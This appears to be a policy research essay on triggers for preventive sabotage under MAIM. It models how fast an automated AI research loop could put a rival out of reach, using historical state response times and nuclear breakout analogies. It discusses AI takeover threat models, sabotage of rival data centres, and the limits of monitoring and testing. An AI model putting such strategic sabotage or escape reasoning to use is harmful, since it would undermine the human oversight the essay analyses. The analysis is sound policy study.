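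Other state actions take years to prepare. Press reports and traces in the software suggest that work on Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, began by 2005 or 2006, at least three years before most of the damage. Most accounts attribute this malicious software to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. New weapons can take even longer. Generous and colleagues note that the first of a new class of American submarines will have taken about 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. A state responding to a fast research loop could therefore use only what it had already prepared.

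In October 1962 the Americans recognised the threat as soon as they saw the photographs, and they had military options ready. In 2007 Bush had the aircraft to destroy Syria's reactor but did not accept that the evidence justified an attack. Olmert immediately accepted that it did, but he needed months to seek American help, prepare the attack and win over his cabinet. Those who ordered Stuxnet had presumably recognised the threat from the start, but they had to build the weapon.

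For AI, recognition is probably the harder of the two requirements. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands already prepare to disrupt foreign technology. But no government has publicly said what degree of automated research it would treat as intolerable.

These few cases are also biased towards success, because when a state never acts there is no response to measure. Ariel Levite, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, told Makovsky that critics summed up American policy towards North Korea and Pakistan as "too early, too early—oops—too late".

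### Low, middle and high response times

The table below uses a documented case for each stage where possible. The shortest and longest detection times come from the Soviet programmes described earlier. Most of the middle column covers the 141 days in the al-Kibar case from Israel's first briefing of the Americans to the strike. That column's last entry, eight weeks to act, includes Israel's cabinet debate, because Israel debated and prepared at the same time.

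Choosing these cases to represent a response to AI is a judgement. Assessment could well take longer than at al-Kibar, where experts had photographs of a familiar type of reactor. Action could take much less than eight weeks if a state already had access to the developer's computers. The totals simply add the stages together, and a real response is unlikely to be the fastest or slowest on record at every stage. The low total also assumes that leaders have agreed on the trigger and that forces are ready to act.

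| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 days (Soviet atomic test, 1949) | About 5 weeks (gap in flights over Cuba, 1962; Barrett and Holland) | More than 14 years (Soviet biological weapons) |
| Assess | 1 day (special estimate on Cuba, 1962; McCone, CIA) | 60 days (American checks on al-Kibar, 2007; Makovsky) | 17 months (estimate on Iran, 2007; Council on Foreign Relations) |
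| Decide | 6 days (blockade of Cuba, 16–22 October 1962; public record) | 25 days (Bush's choice of an ultimatum, 2007; Makovsky) | 6 months (Israel, from Olmert's briefing to the cabinet vote, 2007; Makovsky) |
| Act | Less than a day (Israeli strike, 2007; Makovsky) | 8 weeks (Israel, from Bush's decision to the strike, 2007; Makovsky) | 3 years or more (Stuxnet; judgement based on press reports) |
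| Total | About 2 weeks | About 6 months | Almost 20 years |

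## Why slow responses move the trigger earlier

A state that took about six months to respond would be fast enough for some research loops and far too slow for others. A loop that began at today's pace might take more than a year to put its owner out of reach, but one that began with a large jump might take only a few weeks. The right trigger depends on which kind of loop the state faces.

The argument for an early trigger has four premises:

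1. A fully automated research loop accelerates, so its largest gains come in the final weeks or months.
2. A state's response time is roughly fixed. Cabinets and spies don't work faster because a rival's research does.
3. A trigger is useful only if the warning time covers the response time.
4. A capability threshold at a fixed level gives less warning the faster progress runs.

If all four hold, a slow state has to move its trigger earlier, towards the start of full automation, when the rival's models may not yet have shown any dangerous ability.

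People who accept this reasoning still disagree about how much time there would be. Hendrycks, whom MIRI quotes, expects a loop to take months and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. MIRI replies that the loop might run too fast for that. It uses the nuclear term "breakout" for the step from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. MIRI considers this step so short that the monitoring and speed required seem practically unattainable. Chan and colleagues don't go that far, but they expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. They suggest that governments clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated AI research, which would make an activity the trigger.

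### The latest usable trigger

This example uses the growth law described earlier. It assumes that the exponent λ−β is 0.39 and that the loop starts at a pace that would make software twice as good in 4.5 months. It also assumes that the rival's advantage becomes unstoppable when its software is 1,000 times as good as it was at full automation. Nobody knows the right threshold, so 1,000 is just a round number. The results below are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

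The time software takes to climb from level a to level F, both measured against full automation, is

time = T × (a^(−0.39) − F^(−0.39))

where T = 4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2), or about 16.65 months. For the whole climb, a is 1 and F is 1,000. Since 1,000^(−0.39) is about 0.068, the climb takes 16.65 × (1 − 0.068), or about 15.5 months.

If a state sets a capability threshold at 100 times the starting level, software reaches it after 13.9 months, about 1.6 months before the rival's advantage becomes unstoppable. If software had kept doubling every 4.5 months, that last tenfold improvement would have taken about 15 months. Acceleration therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the warning this threshold gives.

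To find the latest trigger that a state with response time R can use, set the warning time equal to R and solve for a:

a = (F^(−0.39) + R/T)^(−1/0.39)

For a six-month response, R/T is 0.360, the sum in brackets is 0.428, and a is about 8.8. The table gives the results for other response times.

| Response time | Latest usable trigger if progress accelerates | When software reaches it | Latest usable trigger if progress is steady |
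|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 420 times | 15.1 months after full automation | 930 times |
| 3 months | 36 times | 12.5 months | 630 times |
| 6 months | 9 times | 9.5 months | 400 times |
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 3.5 months | 160 times |
| 15.5 months | Full automation itself | 0 months | 92 times |

A state that needs more than 15.5 months to respond has to act before full automation. One that needs 12 months can wait only until software is 1.8 times as good as at the start. Developers currently make that much progress in about four months, so no test of dangerous abilities is likely to identify that moment. In practice, this state would have to respond to the automation itself.

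A state with the middle response time of six months can wait longer. It could let the loop run for more than nine months before starting its response, though it must still start well before the threshold of 100. On these numbers, the trigger should move closer to the start of full automation, but it need not be right at the start.

### How much the answer depends on the loop

The 15.5-month climb is only one possibility, so the next table repeats the calculation with a faster start, weaker acceleration and a delay before improvements help research. In the fast start, software would double in about 11 days at the initial pace, as in Forethought's median case. The rows with a delay come from solving Li and colleagues' equation numerically, assuming the research workforce did not grow in the three months before the loop began.

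| Type of loop | Time to reach 1,000 times | Warning from a threshold at 100 times | Latest trigger for a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, exponent 0.39 | 15.5 months | 1.6 months | 9 times |
| Slow start, exponent 0.39, three-month delay | 33 months | 6.4 months | 110 times |
| Slow start, exponent 0.084 | 34 months | 9.3 months | 210 times |
| Slow start, no acceleration | 45 months | 15 months | 400 times |
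| Fast start, exponent 0.39 | 1.3 months | 4 days | Before full automation |
| Fast start, no acceleration | 3.7 months | 5 weeks | Before full automation |
| Fast start, exponent 0.39, three-month delay | 10 months | Just under 3 months | 12 times |

The 1.3 months would be about 1.5 if the first doubling itself took 11 days, as in the earlier table of successive doublings.

With a fast start, a government that needs six months to respond is too late even if the pace never rises again. The argument therefore depends less on acceleration than its first premise suggests. It requires only that the climb be short compared with the response time, and a large initial jump is enough to make it short. A state that could respond in two weeks would still have some choice about when to act, because in the fast start with an exponent of 0.39 it could wait until software was about ten times better.

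With a slow start, by contrast, the argument depends heavily on the exponent, which the historical evidence on r does not settle. Keeping r at 1.386 and using Forethought's figure of 0.3 for λ gives an exponent of 0.084. That change alone raises the latest trigger for a six-month response from 9 times to 210 times, so a threshold of 100 times would then be early enough.

A three-month delay has a similar effect. If developers could avoid most of the wait for new training runs, the true figure would lie between those in the rows with and without a delay.

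The loop may not accelerate at all. Li and colleagues tried an illustrative range of values for r, chosen to match Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. In that range, r has about a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. When it is, the median time until the equation reaches infinity is about 17 months, but 15 per cent of cases take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. If r were 0.7 and β stayed the same, a loop with a slow start would fade, and a threshold at 100 times would give about seven years' warning, so a government would gain nothing from an early trigger.

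Setting the threshold higher than 1,000 times the starting level would make little difference. If the advantage became unstoppable only at a million times that level, the climb would take about one month longer, because software improves so quickly by then under the accelerating law. The latest trigger for a six-month response would move from 9 times the starting level to 13, or to 14 with no upper limit. But if a tenfold improvement were enough to put the rival out of reach, the whole climb would take under ten months, and a state that needed six months to respond would have to start when software had only doubled.

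### Allowing for luck

A state that starts its response at the last possible moment on the average path will be late whenever the rival's discoveries come sooner than average. Li and colleagues calculated how much earlier the state must start to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the equation reaches infinity. In their model, discoveries occur at random and each one doubles software, again with an exponent of 0.39.

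A state must start responding while the expected doubling time is still at least its response time divided by 2.148. For a 12-month response, that threshold is 5.59 months. The illustrative loop starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so a state that needs 12 months would already have missed the trigger on the first day of full automation. If it started responding that day anyway, it would be too late in about 14 per cent of cases.

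For a six-month response, the same rule gives a doubling time of about 2.8 months. The state would have to begin before the second doubling, which would make software four times as good. On the smooth path with the same endpoint, it could wait until software was 14 times as good. With smaller discoveries, these two figures would be closer together.

Li and colleagues suggest that plans based on this model should use the current doubling time, not a calendar date. A government could use this as a trigger, for example by deciding to respond once a rival's software doubles in less than three months. But it would need regular figures from inside the company, and the pace takes time to establish when discoveries arrive irregularly.

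### Late and incomplete tests

Someone also has to find out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Testing takes time, and a foreign state has to wait for the developer's results or obtain the model and test it. None of the historical response times includes this step, because nobody had to test a reactor for new capabilities.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. MIRI points out that fine-tuning and better tools can extend a model's capabilities considerably after training, in ways its developers don't entirely foresee. A model may therefore pass a safety test one month and fail it the next because somebody found a better way to use it. Developers have also been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software.

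The consequences are much worse in a fast loop. The threshold at 100 times gave 1.6 months of warning, so a test that takes one month leaves only 0.6 months. If testers also miss half of what the software can do, it is really at 200 times when they report 100. Climbing from 200 to 1,000 takes just under a month, so the test uses up all the remaining time. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, the same delay and underestimate would still leave more than nine months.

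Software level is a poor measure of danger. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to combine greater efficiency and new abilities in one number. A real threshold would be a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, and nobody knows whether that ability would appear at 10 times the starting level or 500 times.

A trigger on full automation avoids these tests, although analysts still have to establish that people no longer do the research. The timing argument supports an early trigger, but a capability threshold would work as well as a trigger based on an activity if models crossed it early enough. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before they do so generally. A model might therefore show a dangerous cyber capability before its developer had fully automated research, and a state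 could set its trigger at that capability without relying on the timing argument. The timing argument is strongest for abilities that appear only late in the growth of AI capabilities.

### How fixed is the response time?

The second premise is true in the sense that a rival's faster research doesn't by itself make a government faster. But governments have taken anywhere from days to years to respond, and preparation explains much of the difference. The middle estimate's six months include the time to detect, assess and decide, and a state could finish all three before its final trigger.

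If a government had done this in the loop's first year and needed only the eight weeks in the middle column to act, then under the illustrative law it could wait until software was about 83 times as good as at the start, instead of 9 times. The calculated deadline is for beginning a response, which need not start with an attack. A state could use full automation as the trigger for an investigation and military preparations, and set a later trigger for sabotage.

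Deciding in advance would help a state much more in a slow start than in a fast one. A climb of 1.3 months is shorter than the eight weeks needed to act, so even a government that had already decided would have to attack before full automation or find a faster method.

Response time could also grow during the loop. A company with better AI systems could use them to find spies, repair weaknesses in its software and move its work between data centres, so a cyberattack prepared in January might no longer work in June. The latest usable trigger would then be earlier than the tables show.

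The third premise holds for MAIM, which relies mainly on denial, since a state that had already lost the race might be unable to punish the winner.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors face a version of the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't move nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. It works back from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

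The IAEA's 2001 glossary combined these estimates with target times for detecting the sudden diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is enough that the agency can't rule out a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The target times in the table apply where the IAEA has not been able to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
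|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The more quickly a nuclear material could be made into a weapon, the sooner inspectors aim to detect that it is missing. They don't wait for evidence that anyone has designed a bomb. The argument for an early trigger applies the same reasoning to AI, with full automation in place of the nuclear material.

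Critics have questioned whether even these deadlines allow enough time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal and estimates that American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he finds the one-month detection goal puzzling, because a state could finish the parts before the inspectors' deadline. He also considers a month far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Ten days would not even be enough for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

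The IAEA allows roughly the whole warning time for detection, which is only one of the four stages. That leaves little or no time for assessment, decision and action. The risk of getting caught may still deter a state, and the agency lists deterrence as one purpose of its inspections. But if a state isn't deterred and already has the metal, an inspection probably comes too late. A government that wants to stop the bomb therefore has to start with the plants that produce the material.

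### The year sought in the Iran agreement

The central measure of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke its commitments. The White House said the deal would extend this from two or three months to at least a year for the agreement's first decade.

The limits on Iran's equipment followed from that target. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, Iran could use up to 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium and keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 per cent. Under these limits, Iran would need more than a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Low-enriched uranium is reactor fuel, so the agreement restricted an activity with peaceful uses long before that activity could produce a weapon.

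The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* notes that if Iran's production outpaced inspectors' ability to detect it, Iran would effectively have gained a nuclear weapons capability. It treats a year as sufficient because the United States was comfortable with that figure. The middle estimate of six months would fit within a year with six months to spare, but a response as slow as the 17-month assessment of Iran's own programme would take too long.

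The extra time did not last. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment. During talks to restore the agreement, American officials warned that Iran's programme had advanced too far to recreate the original 12 months, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. By early 2024 Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb in about a week, according to the Arms Control Association (2024).

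Another limitation of breakout time is that it measures technical capacity, not intent, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out. A country could have a breakout time of one week and never build a bomb. An equivalent measure for AI would have the same limitation, because a company could automate all its research without planning to give its government a military advantage.

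### Why the nuclear clock is easier to set

The comparison fails mainly because scientists understand enrichment far better than they understand the returns to AI research. According to a passage that Cochran quotes, 5,000 units of enrichment work a year is enough to produce 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, roughly one significant quantity. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each do roughly one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year to produce that much from natural uranium. Twice as many would need half as long. Starting with low-enriched uranium would save some of the work, which is one reason for capping the stockpile.

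Experts disagree about the result. FDD (2022), a think tank critical of the agreement, cites an independent assessment that put the breakout time closer to seven months than to 12. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. But these disputes are about things engineers can measure, such as the output of a centrifuge. For the AI climb, plausible inputs gave estimates from 1.3 to 45 months, about a thirty-five-fold range, without counting loops that fade.

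Automated AI research also differs from uranium enrichment because the AI it produces improves the research process itself. An estimate of the time remaining could therefore go out of date while a government was still discussing it. An enrichment plant's output stays about the same until its owner adds or improves centrifuges, and inspectors can count the centrifuges.

AI also has no agreed threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear inspections. Inspectors can weigh material and compare it with the records, which helps them detect a state that removes small amounts over many months. Automation may advance just as gradually. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes steps so small that none of them clearly justifies a response. Without an agreed threshold for the steps combined, a rival could reach full automation before anyone agreed that it had crossed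 a line.

A government might still want a year's warning, the margin that American negotiators sought with Iran. Under the illustrative law, the trigger would have to come within the first three and a half months of full automation. With the fast start, it would have to come about 11 months before full automation. The government would have to choose between these triggers before it knew how fast the loop would run.

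## How early is early enough, and what an early trigger costs

Participants in the debate over MAIM disagree about whether full automation would leave a rival enough time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would. They say most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which gives rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project. The essay from MIRI argues that full automation is the latest anyone could wait, and recommends much earlier triggers, based on advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres. Delaney expects the automated research loop to be slow enough for a rival to notice and fast enough to threaten it.

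### How fast is too fast

Hendrycks and Khoja say that David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, has claimed a loop could take only "days to weeks", too little time for anyone to respond. They are probably referring to the essay from MIRI, which belongs to a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay says some people find it plausible that a loop would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, but it gives no figure in days or weeks. Abecassis may have given the figure elsewhere.

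The essay's argument doesn't depend on such a short time. In the previous examples, a loop with a fast start and no acceleration made software 1,000 times better in 3.7 months, while a typical state response took six months. "Months to years" therefore includes some loops that a typical response could stop and others that it couldn't. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the projections, they could be wrong about the time to disrupt.

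Their fallback, if full automation proves too close to superintelligence, is for states to enforce earlier triggers using the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM recommends. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of attack will make rivals accept inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish an activity that it can't see without inspections. The state might have to threaten ordinary AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, and rivals would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

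### When a rival has both a reason and the time to attack

Delaney thinks a very fast loop would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage, because China could keep up. The gap between the two countries is what matters, not whether either has passed some absolute level.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. The table shows what that lag would mean in three of the earlier examples if the follower took the same path as the leader.

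| Type of loop | Time for the leader to reach 1,000 times | Leader's software compared with the follower's at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start, no acceleration | 45 months | 2.5 times as good |
| Slow start, exponent 0.39 | 15.5 months | About 110 times as good |
| Fast start, no acceleration | 3.7 months | More than 1,000 times as good |

The follower could probably tolerate the gap in the first case. In the last case, the gap is enormous, but a government that needed six months to respond would be too late. Only the middle case gives that government both a reason to attack and the time to do so, and nobody knows whether a 110-fold gap would be decisive. A government that could respond in two weeks would also have time in the last case. The follower could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models, or it could fall further behind for lack of chips.

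### Why timing alone does not single out full automation

The timing argument sets only a latest date for the trigger. In the fast start with no acceleration, which takes 3.7 months, a state that needs a year to respond has to begin about eight months before full automation. A state as slow as the slowest stages in the historical table, which add up to almost 20 years, would have had to object to AI research before modern language models existed. A very quick state can often wait until well after full automation.

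Full automation is therefore the latest usable trigger only if a state's response time equals the length of the loop. Any earlier trigger would also leave enough time, even one so early that it amounts to a ban on all AI research. A government therefore needs some other reason not to keep moving the trigger earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja also chose full automation because they want to attach the threat of sabotage to an especially risky way of developing AI, so that rivals turn to safer ones. A country could avoid setting off this trigger and still keep most of its AI industry, including research in which AI systems assist people. The choice therefore depends on how well the trigger distinguishes a bid for dominance from ordinary development, and an earlier trigger may do this less well.

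### Triggers on chips and data centres

MIRI's essay considers a trigger set slightly before full automation, based on the capabilities that would make automation possible, but argues that it would be hard to define narrowly. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so the trigger would apply to most new frontier models.

The essay proposes setting the trigger on hardware instead. Foreign governments can see chip factories and data centres without inspections, which avoids the circularity. Both also take years to build, so even a slow state would have time to respond. The essay opens by recalling Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *Time* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air.

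But developers may already have enough chips for a loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers. A limit low enough to rule out a loop would then require companies to give up computing power they already own, and making a country give something up is usually harder than deterring it from acquiring it. A limit on new construction would be easier to enforce but would do little to prevent a loop that relied only on better software.

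A hardware trigger would also affect everyone else who uses the chips. The essay accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, later work by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances by agreement while preserving access to current, safe applications. An agreement would make the trigger easier to justify, because a country that violated it would have broken a promise, and nobody would have to prove that the country planned to dominate the world.

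### How often an alarm would be false

If a rival's model had broken into military networks, few people would doubt that it was dangerous. The early signs of automated research are much weaker evidence of danger, because most of them also have ordinary explanations.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival is running a fully automated loop. Its intelligence service raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where there is a loop and in 20 per cent of cases where there isn't. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 100 loops and 80 correct alarms. The other 900 cases would produce 180 false alarms. Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31 per cent, would be correct.

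This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

chance that an alarm is real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance, before any alarm, that a situation is a real loop, d is the share of real loops that set off an alarm, and f is the share of harmless situations that do. If the service cut f to 2 per cent, it would get only 18 false alarms, and 82 per cent of the alarms would be real.

| Chance of a loop before the alarm | Alarm is real, with false alarms in 20% of harmless situations | Alarm is real, with false alarms in 2% |
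|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 82% |
| 1% | 4% | 29% |

The bottom row matters for triggers set long before full automation is likely. When real loops are rare, even a good intelligence service produces mostly false alarms.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If the service checked once a month and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm about a harmless rival within a year would be 93 per cent at the higher error rate and 22 per cent at the lower one. Real errors would probably cluster, because the same misleading source can fool analysts month after month.

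Even when an alarm about automation is correct, the loop may not accelerate. In the range of values that Li and colleagues used for illustration, the chance of acceleration was about 74 per cent. At that rate, a government that is 82 per cent sure a rival has fully automated its research can be only about 61 per cent sure that the rival has an accelerating loop. But a loop that doesn't accelerate could still be dangerous if it starts fast.

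Hardware triggers have a different source of error. A satellite can confirm almost beyond doubt that a data centre exists, but most data centres are no threat to other countries. A state that attacked on this basis would often hit one that posed no danger.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Whether 31 per cent is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of attacking a harmless project, and M the net amount a state saves by attacking a dangerous one in time. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, attacking is worthwhile when

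q × M > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + M)

With a 31 per cent chance, the attack is worthwhile only if a miss would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. With an 82 per cent chance, it would be worthwhile even if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss.

Under MAIM's assumptions, a miss could mean permanent domination by a rival. If that were 100 times as bad as a mistaken attack, a state should act on a probability of 1 per cent. The government in the example would then attack on its initial estimate of 10 per cent, before its intelligence service had reported anything. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also be catastrophic. If the two errors were equally bad, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent sure.

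Acting on an alarm is worth less if the attack might fail. MIRI's essay points out that a developer whose training run was sabotaged could restart from a saved version of the model, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the research but never stopped it. If such doubts reduced M from four times F to twice F, the required probability would rise from 20 to 33 per cent, and an alarm with a 31 per cent chance of being real would no longer justify acting.

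A state can also wait for better evidence and risk being late. Suppose the early trigger has the 20 per cent false-alarm rate and the later one has the 2 per cent rate, while both detect 80 per cent of real loops. In 1,000 situations, 100 of them real loops, waiting would avoid 162 mistaken attacks. If half of the later responses still arrived in time, waiting would let 40 more loops succeed. The early trigger would be better only if a successful loop did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken attack. If nine in ten of the later responses arrived in time, it would have to do about 20 times as much harm.

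Slow responses make waiting more dangerous, which is a reason for an early trigger. But a government also has to consider how many harmless projects it would attack, which the timing argument leaves out.

### Automation without a clear line to cross

The calculation treats a loop as either present or absent. In practice, AI systems take over research little by little. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear war, where the launch of a missile is unmistakable, and ask at what point in a gradual advance China would draw its line.

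A trigger set at full automation, when no human researchers remain, would be easy to avoid, even though it sounds clear. A company could keep a few researchers for the hardest decisions, truthfully deny that it had fully automated its research, and still pull far ahead. Even if people still did 5 per cent of the work, research could run up to 20 times as fast as before.

Counting human approvals is no easier. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, as the paper acknowledges. A manager could sign off a thousand experiments a day without reading them, which would be approval in some sense but would do little to slow the automated research.

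A state could choose a lower threshold, such as AI systems leading 90 per cent of a company's research. It would then have to measure that share inside a foreign company and explain why 90 per cent was intolerable when it had accepted 85. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability across most tasks) as an example. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation on its own. That may be true, but a careful rival would probably try to avoid appearing to have such a fleet.

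In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, argues against preventive attacks altogether because he expects progress to be gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, none of which would let one country dominate the rest, and to arrive unevenly, with some fields far ahead of others. He also expects that scientific discoveries would still take years to turn into working products, and that the main dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, will build up separately.

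The slow pace of testing and manufacturing supports Mazarr's view that no sudden shift is coming. But gradual progress can still be fast. A loop that improved software by 1 per cent at a time could make it 1,000 times better in under four months. Mazarr also accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts, so leaders who expected a sudden shift might attack even if he is right.

### Attacks on poor intelligence

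Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier written one of the first critiques of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which appeared a few days after the proposal. By Mazarr's later account, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In a passage he quotes, they predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

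An early trigger could make this problem worse, because leaders would have to act when the evidence is weakest. It could also help, because a state that starts early has time to check an alarm before it does anything irreversible. The net effect depends on whether the state uses the extra months to investigate or to attack.

Governments have made both kinds of mistake before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that countries have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when doing so would have made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq partly over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

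Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would carry out their threats, because governments regard training an AI model as normal business and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. The victim might also retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even an attack without missiles could be extremely risky for China. These doubts are stronger for an early trigger, because a threat to go to war over a company that has stopped using human researchers is harder to believe than a threat to go to war over a model that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

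Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with strategic circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. As officials learn what superintelligence could do, they may come to see the attempt to build it as the aggressive act. That could happen, but a state that set an early trigger before norms had changed would have to persuade its own public and allies as well as its rival.

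### Reasons to hide or hurry

Any trigger gives a rival a reason to hide what would set it off. Mowshowitz calls the rewards for secrecy immense, and full automation of AI research is unusually easy to hide because it needs no new buildings. Chip factories are much harder to hide, though a country could disperse its data centres or put them underground.

Using full automation as the trigger could also encourage a rival to hurry. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. A developer that expected sabotage after full automation might therefore collect chips and improve its models while people still officially led the research. It could then automate the rest at once, so that progress began with a large jump instead of a slow start. This would remove much of the warning the trigger was meant to provide. In its hurry, the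 developer would probably also spend less time checking whether its systems were safe.

In RAND's mathematical model of the race, each country weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up. A threat of sabotage adds to the risks, which is its purpose under MAIM, but it could also make being first more valuable if the winner no longer had to fear attack. The net effect depends on whether a country believes it can finish before being attacked.

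In a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and his co-authors argue that a country loses its programme whether it halts to avoid an attack or suffers one, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack comes. This objection is strongest against hardware triggers, which would require a country to give up nearly all advanced AI. It is weaker against a trigger on full automation, because a country that complied could continue research led by people.

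Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that hiding and protecting a project would take resources a rival could have used for research. If the rival did so anyway and refused to negotiate, they say, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a country might protect its data centres simply because someone had threatened to destroy them. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to make war less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. A state that treated such precautions as proof of aggression would often be wrong.

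### Ambiguous threats and graded steps

Deterrence may still be possible without a precise line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and that no rival has tried to find out. Laws also use words such as "reasonable" without precisely defining them. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility probably makes Russia more careful.

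In these examples, the uncertainty is mostly about how a state would respond. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, and radar can follow an aircraft. With automated research, a state may not know whether its rival has done anything. An ambiguous threat may still deter a rival that believes spies are watching, but it does not reduce false alarms.

States can also communicate through their actions. MAIM's steps form an escalation ladder, so a state can stop before the severe ones. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate. He sees this partly as a way to answer doubts about China's credibility, since China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and then doing little.

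Graded steps suit an early trigger because they make a false alarm less harmful. Under the rule above, if a mild step against a harmless project did one ninety-ninth as much harm as a miss, a state could take that step on a 1 per cent suspicion. If a mistaken missile attack would be as bad as a miss, the state could still require 50 per cent confidence before launching one. It could respond to the first signs of full automation with more spying or a private warning, and wait for stronger evidence before using force.

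But a ladder takes time. A state that waited a month after each of four steps to see whether its rival backed down would need four months, and in the fast start without acceleration, the rival would be out of reach in 3.7 months. To use a ladder against such a loop, the state would have to start before full automation or shorten the steps. Mild steps also warn the rival, which could use the time to repair its defences or hide its work.

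### Whether the danger comes from the race itself

Hendrycks and Khoja think many objections to MAIM are really objections to the race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments whether or not anyone had proposed a deterrence scheme. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. They think discussing triggers in advance, agreeing on graded steps and allowing inspections would make such a war less likely.

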